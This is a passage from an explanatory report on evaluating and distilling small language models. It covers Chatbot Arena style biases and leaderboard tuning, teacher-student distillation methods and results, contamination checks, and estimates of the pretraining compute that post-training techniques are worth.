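A null model would fail with human voters, who can see that it hasn't answered, but they share some of the automated judges' tastes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the arena's rating formula: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which their makers offered as smaller versions of their main models, fell below most of the leading models. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, rose substantially and reached third place on hard requests.

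This adjustment may remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and that their method can't separate length from quality in such cases. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later applied the same approach to emotional tone.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, makes a harsher criticism. Its staff checked 500 arena votes, disagreed with 52 percent of them, and concluded that voters reward answers that look competent over answers that are correct. Random votes would produce about as much disagreement if there were no ties. It's hard to believe that the votes as a whole are that uninformative, given how closely the ratings follow other measures, and the company has a commercial interest in expert labelling. Still, its examples show that voters sometimes choose false answers.

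Developers can also tune for these tastes. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The arena later called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 the ordinary version of Maverick ranked 260th, while GPT-4.5, which had reached first place a month before the experimental Maverick reached second, still ranked 96th.

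*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how far the arena's rules encouraged this. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at Cohere, which has its own models on the arena, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A rating depends partly on a model's strength and partly on luck, so a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best rating will, on average, overstate that model's strength. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

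Arena replied that the margins of error on those two ratings overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by picking the best result. The size of the effect matters more, and it is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, enough for a 57 percent chance of beating an otherwise equal model. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough for a 52 percent chance, and expected even this to disappear as new votes came in. On either estimate, private testing could reorder closely ranked models but couldn't lift an 8-billion-parameter model to the top.

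In another experiment, which matters more for small models, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, changing only how much of the data came from the arena. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model to compare answers to 500 difficult arena requests.

| Share of arena data | Win rate | MMLU |
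|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model went from losing three-quarters of its comparisons to a tie, with no extra training compute and no gain in knowledge. Arena objected that the result came from an automated judge and so is weak evidence about Arena's own ratings. The objection is reasonable, but many claims about small models also rely on automated judges. Arena's requests are also repetitive enough that developers can benefit from preparing for them. About a fifth of the requests Cohere received from the site over several months were duplicates or close to it.

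### What a tie is worth

Preferences are still useful evidence. Someone who wants help with a letter is the right person to say which letter is better, and a small model that writes it equally well saves money. Automated scores are informative too. When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The 0.98 correlation with the arena is high, but it covers models of very different quality and leaves room for large errors on individual ones. We should expect those errors in models tuned to a judge's preferences, such as Gemma with SimPO.

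Small models have also made progress with voters. In November 2026, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top 15 places. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, ranked 84th, ahead of GPT-4.5. Granite 4.2 3B, with 3 billion parameters, ranked 305th, two places above the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

In these comparisons, the smaller model may have taken more compute to train than the larger one. In April 2026, Gemma 4 31B was level with Qwen3.5 397B, which has 13 times as many parameters but uses only 17 billion of them on any one token. If both had been trained on the same amount of text, Gemma would have taken nearly twice as much compute as Qwen.

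Ratings do tend to rise with ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page compares the new model, which reasons at length before it answers, with an earlier one of similar size:

| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 1,365 | 1,452 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 20.8% | 89.2% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
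| Using software tools (τ2-bench, retail) | 6.6% | 86.4% |

The newer model is better on every line. But its lead of 87 rating points means that visitors would choose its answer over the older model's only 62 percent of the time, even though it completes most of the tool-use tasks and the older model fails nearly all of them. GPT-4 Turbo achieved a slightly higher win rate against itself, 64 percent, just by writing longer answers, though a judge model picked the winners in that test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A modest lead can therefore reflect either a very large improvement in ability or no improvement.

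By the same arithmetic, two models can tie even when one is less capable. Suppose both models can handle 95 percent of requests, and only the large one can handle the other 5 percent. If visitors slightly prefer the small model's style and choose it 53 percent of the time on the ordinary requests, it wins 0.95 × 53, or about 50 percent, of all votes, even though it fails every difficult request. Only a separate test of the difficult requests would reveal the difference.

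## Capability tests of distilled models

A model's win rate can rise without any gain in ability, so the stronger claims about small models rely on tests with right and wrong answers. On some of these tests, small models have scored close to much larger ones, and occasionally higher. Many of the most successful small models were distilled from stronger ones.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

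A student model can learn to match the teacher's probabilities, learn to copy its text, or write its own text for the teacher to score. For example, if a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can come next, the student can learn the probability the teacher gives each word, learn only the word the teacher chose, or choose a word itself and have the teacher score it.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
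|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.20 |

*Probability matching* trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole column. Its loss at each word is

loss = Σ p(w) log[p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ means adding up over all possible words. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between teacher and student. In the example it is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.01) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.79) + 0.02 × log(0.02/0.20), or 3.82, and it falls to zero when the columns agree. From a single word, the student learns both that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. But whoever trains it needs the teacher's probability for every possible word, which companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold. Both models also normally have to split text into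 tokens in the same way.

*Text distillation* needs only the teacher's answers, so anyone who can use the teacher can do it. The student trains on those answers just as it would on human-written ones. If the teacher writes "Canberra" nine times out of ten and the student gives that word a probability of 0.01, the student's loss on each of those nine samples is −log 0.01, or 4.61. Over many samples, the student gets the same target as in probability matching, but each sample carries much less information.

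With either method, the student practises only on text that the teacher wrote. If it then makes an early mistake in a long calculation, it has to continue from a position that its training never covered. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and gives the probability that it would have chosen each word. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares text distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and the on-policy method to having a coach rate your own moves.

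If the student writes "Sydney", its penalty is log(0.79/0.08), or 2.29. Averaged over the words the student might choose, the loss is

loss = Σ q(w) log[q(w) / p(w)]

which comes to 2.22. The two models have swapped places in the formula, so researchers call this the *reverse* divergence and the one used in probability matching the *forward* divergence. The teacher only has to read the student's answer, which takes a single pass through the model. But it must supply probabilities for text that another model wrote, so in practice the trainer usually has to own the teacher or choose an open-weight one.

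### Imitation without capability

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models. They started from base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online.

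About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out requests for code because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers.

The imitation models did no better on tests of ability than the base models they came from. More imitation data did not improve results on exam questions, programming or factual recall, and some scores fell. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the base model did so 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81 percent of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a point about reinforcement learning with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary,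 but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate models on them. The table gives scores out of 100 on that test.

| Model | Base model | Trained on broad conversations | Trained on similar questions |
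|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

The narrow training closed almost two-thirds of the gap for the larger model. Some of this improvement may come from the format of the answers. The test requires an exact match, so a model that had learned to reply in paragraphs could lose marks for facts it knew, and practice at short answers would help.

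Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, and that developers of open models should work on better base models. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods. They trained on whatever conversations they could collect and did not use ChatGPT to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning in small models

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got much better results from text distillation. Its model DeepSeek-R1 had learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. Adding about 200,000 samples of general material brought the set to 804,745 samples, three-quarters of them mathematics or code. The samples averaged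 5,355 tokens, so the set had about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the ChatGPT study.

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six smaller open models on this set, without reinforcement learning. The table shows four of them, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year. MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier contest problems. All scores are percentages.

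| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B with reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B, 37B active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
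| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored only about half as high as GPT-4o on programming. DeepSeek-AI calls the mathematics result "superior performance compared to the best closed-source models". This overstates the result, because OpenAI's o1, a closed model that also reasons at length, scored 79.2 percent on AIME 2024.

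On a larger set of 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and GPT-4o wrote 711. If the 1.5-billion-parameter student writes as much as R1 does, it performs about as many operations per problem as a 19-billion-parameter model writing answers of GPT-4o's length, so it needs more inference compute than its size suggests. The extra text doesn't explain the whole result, though. GPT-4o reached only 13.4 percent on AIME 2024 even when it could make 64 attempts and submit its most common answer, so the student had also learned to use a long answer productively.

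Reinforcement learning without a teacher did much worse than distillation. DeepSeek-AI ran it on a 32-billion-parameter base model for over 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. The resulting model scored 26 points lower than the distilled one on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI also reports that its early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the model tended to repeat itself as its answers grew longer.

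Training the 32-billion-parameter student for two or three passes over the samples took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, excluding the compute used for the teacher. Tuning R1, the teacher, took 147,000 GPU hours, which includes creating the samples but not pretraining its base model. DeepSeek-AI concludes that going beyond what existing models can do may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

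### Feedback on every word

Alibaba combined text distillation with the on-policy method. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the company tuned its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, then used them as teachers for six smaller ones. The students first imitated the teachers' text and then wrote their own answers, adjusting their probabilities towards the teacher's at each word. To measure the benefit, the researchers took an 8-billion-parameter student after its text distillation and continued its training in two ways.

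| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. Reinforcement learning gives the student model one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of words long, so the score doesn't show which step went wrong. In distillation, a teacher model gives feedback on every word.

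Yang and colleagues also claim that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. This is weak evidence, because each gain is one extra problem out of 30.

Thinking Machines replicated the saving. It used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60 to 70 percent on AIME 2024, with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP split almost equally between teacher and student. It estimated that further text distillation would have needed 9 times as much compute to reach the same score, or 30 times if the teacher had to write new examples. Those estimates assume that a trend seen up to 400,000 examples continues to two million. Pretraining the student had taken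 about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the on-policy stage. Pretraining Qwen3-32B, the teacher for which the company calculated its costs, would have taken four times as much compute as pretraining the student.

The small Qwen3 models also do well against larger models when neither reasons at length. In its brief-answer mode, Qwen3-4B scored 84.8 percent on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-72B, an older model with 18 times as many parameters, scored 83.6 percent. But the larger model led by 9 points on programming and by 16 on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

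### Students that passed their teachers

A student model can outscore its teacher if someone selects the teacher's better answers for training. Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, learned largely from text that other models generated. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) names GPT-4o as its teacher. The developers often had a model answer the same question several times and kept the most common answer, and they ran generated code to see if it worked.

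If a teacher gets a problem right 60 percent of the time, the most common of 11 independent answers will be right at least 75 percent of the time. A student trained on the most common answers therefore learns from answers that are right more often than the teacher's individual ones.

Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 scored 56.1 percent on the science test GPQA and 80.4 percent on MATH, a large set of contest problems. GPT-4o, its teacher, scored 50.6 and 74.6. Phi-4 was ahead on only those two of the 13 tests. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 percent and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Distillation probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same size, scored 5.4 and even the 72-billion-parameter version scored only 10.2.

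Phi-4 has relatively few parameters, but it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.7 times the training compute of GPT-3.

More recent work has used larger size gaps between student and teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter student that outscored its 8-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The teacher, which had been trained on these puzzles with reinforcement learning, solved 64.5 percent. A 1.7-billion-parameter student also improved from 10 percent to above 41 percent on AIME 2024 in 150 updates, compared with about 25 percent for reinforcement learning. The method is fast, but the final score isn't a record for a model of this size, since Alibaba's own released version scores 48.3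 percent when it reasons at length.

A copy of the same model can't simply replace a stronger teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had models teach themselves by showing the teaching copy extra information, such as the solution to a problem. This made five reasoning models worse at long chains of reasoning.

Large models also benefit from distillation. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Nvidia's flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each trained for a different field. When a technique improves models of every size, a small model that uses it may outperform older large models without matching new ones.

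### Where the students fell short

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions or something close to them. DeepSeek-AI removed training text that shared a sequence of about ten words with a test question, and took its mathematics problems only from contests before 2023. It admits that this filter misses paraphrases. The filter also couldn't remove test questions from the pretraining data of the student models, which came from Alibaba and Meta.

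Yang and colleagues tested several of the R1 students on AIME 2025, which is a better check than an older contest because it took place after DeepSeek had trained those models. They also used a version of AIME 2024 translated into 55 languages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 56.3 | 29.3 |
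| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 33.7 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (a teacher) | 81.4 | 72.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 65.6 | 60.7 |

R1 lost about 10 points on the newer contest, which suggests the questions were harder. Three of its students lost more than 20. The 32-billion-parameter student was 7 points behind R1 on the 2024 questions and 20 behind on the 2025 ones, so the gap grew by about four problems out of 30. The student's base model may have seen some of the older questions, or the student may have learned a narrower skill than R1's. The results on translated questions partly support the second explanation. R1's samples were mostly in English and Chinese, and its students did far worse in other languages, while R1 lost only 6 points.

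The Qwen3 students held up much better on both tests. Even Qwen3-4B came within 5 points of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, which is hard to explain as imitation of style. However, that contest is a weaker check on the Qwen3 students because it took place before Alibaba released them.

The next table compares four students with larger models on other kinds of task. In each pair, the larger model is also a teacher.

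| Student and larger model | Equal, close or ahead | Well behind | Check for contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B imitation model and ChatGPT | Raters' preferences | Factual recall, exam questions, programming | Removed test requests that resembled the training data |
| R1 student, 32B, and DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500; short tool-use tasks (53.5 against 56.9) | Regional knowledge (68.0 against 82.7); instructions over several turns (31.3 against 67.7) | Removed close word-for-word matches from DeepSeek's data |
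| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 (97.4 against 97.2); short tool-use tasks (68.1 against 70.3) | Retrieval from texts of 128,000 tokens (72.0 against 83.5); regional knowledge (67.8 against 73.7) | Removed some reasoning problems that resembled validation questions |
| phi-4 and GPT-4o | GPQA, MATH | Factual recall; following exact instructions (63.0 against 84.8) | Filtered the data and tested on a new contest |

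Phi-4's check was the most convincing of these. Its developers tested it on the November 2024 AMC, the qualifying contest for AIME, after they had collected all their training data and finalized its settings. It outscored much larger models, so its mathematics results don't come from having seen the questions.

Text length seems to matter as well as subject. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both scored 94.7 percent at retrieving information from texts of 4,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens the larger model led by more than 11 points, and the gap stayed about that size up to 128,000 tokens.

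There is much less evidence on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The tool-use test mostly checks whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1 scored 49.2 percent on fixing bugs in real software projects but gives no such score for the models distilled from it.

### Why later students learned more

The ChatGPT imitators were trained mostly on finished answers, which show little of the reasoning behind them. R1's samples include that reasoning, with its false starts and corrections, so a student model can learn a procedure and use it on new problems. The R1 students also trained on far more text. No one has separated these two effects by comparing the studies directly, but quantity alone seems unlikely to explain the difference in results, because adding more chat data didn't help the imitators.

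Computers can also check answers in mathematics and programming, so DeepSeek-AI could discard wrong solutions and Microsoft could run the code. General chat answers are harder to filter, and broad knowledge can't be reduced to a few procedures. The narrow success with Natural Questions had already suggested that imitation works best when it focuses on one kind of task.

Better base models also helped. Yang and colleagues report that, before any tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 60.8 percent on MATH and Llama 3 8B scored 20.5 percent. After tuning on the same R1 samples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0 percent. These results support Gudibande and colleagues' earlier claim that progress would depend on the base model.

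Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested reasoning and factual recall separately. The facts were 25 tables of random digits, which a model could only memorize. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching calculation, which requires holding one result while computing another. They trained students on 20 of the tables and on simple chains of lookups. One teacher had also memorized the other five tables, and another could also do branching calculations.

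After on-policy distillation, students of the skilled teacher solved 79 percent of branching calculations with structures they had never seen, up from under 1 percent. Students of the knowledgeable teacher answered only 13 percent of questions about the new tables, but each question required four correct lookups. If the lookups succeed independently, that score implies about 60 percent accuracy on each one, compared with 10 percent from guessing. The students had therefore learned much of the tables, but not enough to use them in longer calculations, where they scored 0.5 percent.

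The cause was largely the reverse divergence. A language model gives every word a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the Canberra example, a training step with the forward divergence raises the score for "Canberra" in proportion to 0.89, the difference between the teacher's probability (0.90) and the student's (0.01). With the reverse divergence the figure is only 0.07, because the formula weights each word by how likely the student is to choose it. If the student gave "Canberra" a one-in-a-million chance, the figure would be about 0.00002, and the student would hardly learn the fact. A student that already knows the individual steps of a calculation doesn't have this problem, because it often writes the right step by itself and training only has to make it do so more often.

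When Tang and Yang switched to the forward divergence, the student learned much more of the teacher's factual knowledge. Text distillation has the same objective, so R1's students and phi-4 could have learned facts from their teachers, but only facts that appeared in the training text. A few billion tokens of mathematics and code contain very little of what a large model learns in pretraining.

The same pattern appeared on real tests, where on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve scores on questions about recent facts. In the experiment with artificial tables, the teachers and students were the same size, so the result there reflects the training method rather than a small model's limited capacity. A smaller student may be limited by both the method and its capacity.

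## Controlled experiments: how far tuning and distillation can substitute for compute

The R1 students and phi-4 differ from their larger rivals in size, pretraining data and tuning all at once, so their scores can't show how much compute any one technique replaced. Some researchers have tried to measure that by converting a technique's effect on test scores into the pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Others have trained series of models that differ in only one respect.

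### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is C′/C, where C is the pretraining compute of a model that has the technique and C′ is the pretraining compute that a similar model without it would need to reach the same score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimates of this gain, covering techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

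One case involves a verifier, a model that rates proposed solutions so that a system can generate many and submit the best. Training the verifier on people's marks for each step, instead of on final answers alone, raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points, from 52 percent. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72 percent without the step marks, 20 points more than the smaller model scored without them. If scores rise by a fixed amount each time pretraining compute doubles, the step marks raised the score as much as multiplying that compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

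More generally, if a technique adds g points and ten times the compute adds s points, then

gain = 10^(g/s)

If ten times the pretraining compute adds 10 points on a test, a technique that also adds 10 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 10-point improvement has a gain of 100,000, because matching it would take five tenfold increases in compute. A huge gain can therefore mean either that the technique is powerful or that more pretraining compute barely improves scores on that test.

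| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
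| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; over 67 on mathematics | 10% |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Over 3,900 on human preference; over 130 on three other tests; none on many | 0.31% |

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' compute as a lower bound on the gain. Most gains were more than fivefold, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute. The verifier's 26-fold gain comes from a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters that beat the 175-billion-parameter version on word problems. Both models had been fine-tuned on such problems, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the small model used about 200 times its normal inference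 compute.

The gain measured on one test doesn't carry over to others. For the model fine-tuned on scientific papers, a fitted trend gives a gain of 5 on school word problems, 67 on university course problems and 1,700 on the contest problems in MATH. Adding majority voting raises the MATH figure to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues say some of these numbers look implausibly high.

The InstructGPT figures need similar care. The compute gain of 3,900 is the product of a gain of 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 130 for reinforcement learning, and no two models in the study differed in compute by that factor. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because the models were tuned directly for what the test measured. One of the three tests with a gain of 130 is TruthfulQA, where the small tuned model beat plain GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. Yet human judges rated the small model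 slightly less truthful than plain GPT-3 of the same size. If both results are right, plain GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew, and the gain of 130 reflects that decline rather than a benefit from tuning.

The figure for learning from a larger model is also uncertain. It comes from Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that imitated explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, and Davidson and colleagues consider a range of 4 to 24 times Orca's. The figure also leaves out the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some 250 times as much as Orca.

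For a compute threshold, how far a developer could cut pretraining compute without losing performance matters more than how much extra compute a technique is worth. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the first measure, describing a gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. The two measures agree only if a technique works equally well at every scale, and many don't. Asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. A technique worth ten times the compute in a large model may therefore not make up for a tenfold cut.

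Later estimates of the gain from reasoning are in the same range as the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o and estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to around 10 times as much pretraining. That estimate covers only science and mathematics tests.

### Distillation at equal compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, included the teacher's compute in the total. They pretrained students to match a teacher's output probabilities and compared them with models of the same size trained on text in the usual way. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

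The total compute for distillation is approximately

6N₁D₁ + 2N₂D₁ + 6N₂D₂

where N₁ and D₁ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N₂ and D₂ are the teacher's. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher over the student's training text, and the third is the teacher's own pretraining. (The researchers used a more exact formula that includes attention.) Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion.

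| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Compared with the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.3 times |
| Student's training and the teacher's pretraining | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 11 times |
| All three | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 13 times |

When the compute count included the teacher's pretraining, ordinary training always produced a student with a lower loss for the same total compute. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher would therefore do better to train it directly. If a teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation is more efficient up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up, because with enough text a model can learn everything its size allows, whereas a distilled model is also limited by its teacher's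 errors.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula of the form

L₁ = L₂ + g · (A/N₁^α + B/D₁^β)^γ

where L₁ is the student's loss, L₂ is the teacher's, and the second term is the student's failure to imitate the teacher. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. A larger student or more training shrinks the second term, but the factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose a new teacher has a loss of 2.4 instead of 2.6, but the imitation term rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The student's loss then goes up, from 2.8 to 2.9.

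This *capacity gap* depends on both the student's size and how much it has trained. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a larger training budget changes which teacher is best. It also notes that the formula describes pretraining on a fixed body of text, while in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns.

The experiments measured loss on web text, so they don't rule out larger compute savings on reasoning. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did far better at reasoning with a teacher than a similar model did with reinforcement learning alone. The experiments do suggest that distillation still requires the compute used to train the teacher, and that the savings come from using a teacher someone else has already trained or training many students from one teacher.

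### Reasoning distillation or a larger model

Teaching a student model to reason at length also takes more training compute, because the training examples are five to twenty times longer than ordinary answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer would do better to spend that compute fine-tuning a larger model on short answers.

One teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same requests with its reasoning mode on and off. Base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were then fine-tuned on one set of answers or the other, so that only the reasoning differed. The main dataset had 1.3 million examples. The table gives average scores, in percent, on open-ended mathematics and on general multiple-choice questions.

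| Student | Mathematics, short answers | Mathematics, reasoning | Multiple choice, short answers | Multiple choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Reasoning models usually outperformed short-answer models of the same size, but short-answer models usually did better at equal compute. A 7-billion-parameter short-answer model did about as well on general multiple-choice questions as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model and took a fifth of the compute to fine-tune. On open-ended mathematics, it roughly matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which took 1.6 times as much compute to fine-tune. The reasoning models also wrote 7 to 15 times as much text when answering, and their wrong answers were longer than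 their right ones.

The exception was open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above, where reasoning models were among the most accurate for their inference compute. The paper is less clear about training compute. One passage says that no reasoning model matched a short-answer model at equal training compute, while another says that reasoning models reached the best available trade-off between accuracy and training compute at 7 billion parameters and above. Using reasoning for a quarter to a half of the examples gave most of the benefit with much less compute.

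These totals cover the students' fine-tuning but not the teacher or, more importantly here, the pretraining of the base models. Even at an average of 5,000 tokens each, 1.3 million examples would total 6.5 billion tokens, while developers now pretrain small models on trillions. If all the base models had seen the same amount of text, the 14-billion-parameter one would have taken nearly five times as much pretraining compute as the 3-billion one. On that assumption, the scores give a rough compute-equivalent gain for reasoning in the 3-billion-parameter student.

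| Task | Size of short-answer model with the same score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | Over 14B | Over 4.7 |
| Open-ended general tasks | About 13B | 4.2 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | About 10B | 3.5 |
| Multiple-choice general questions | About 4.6B | 1.5 |

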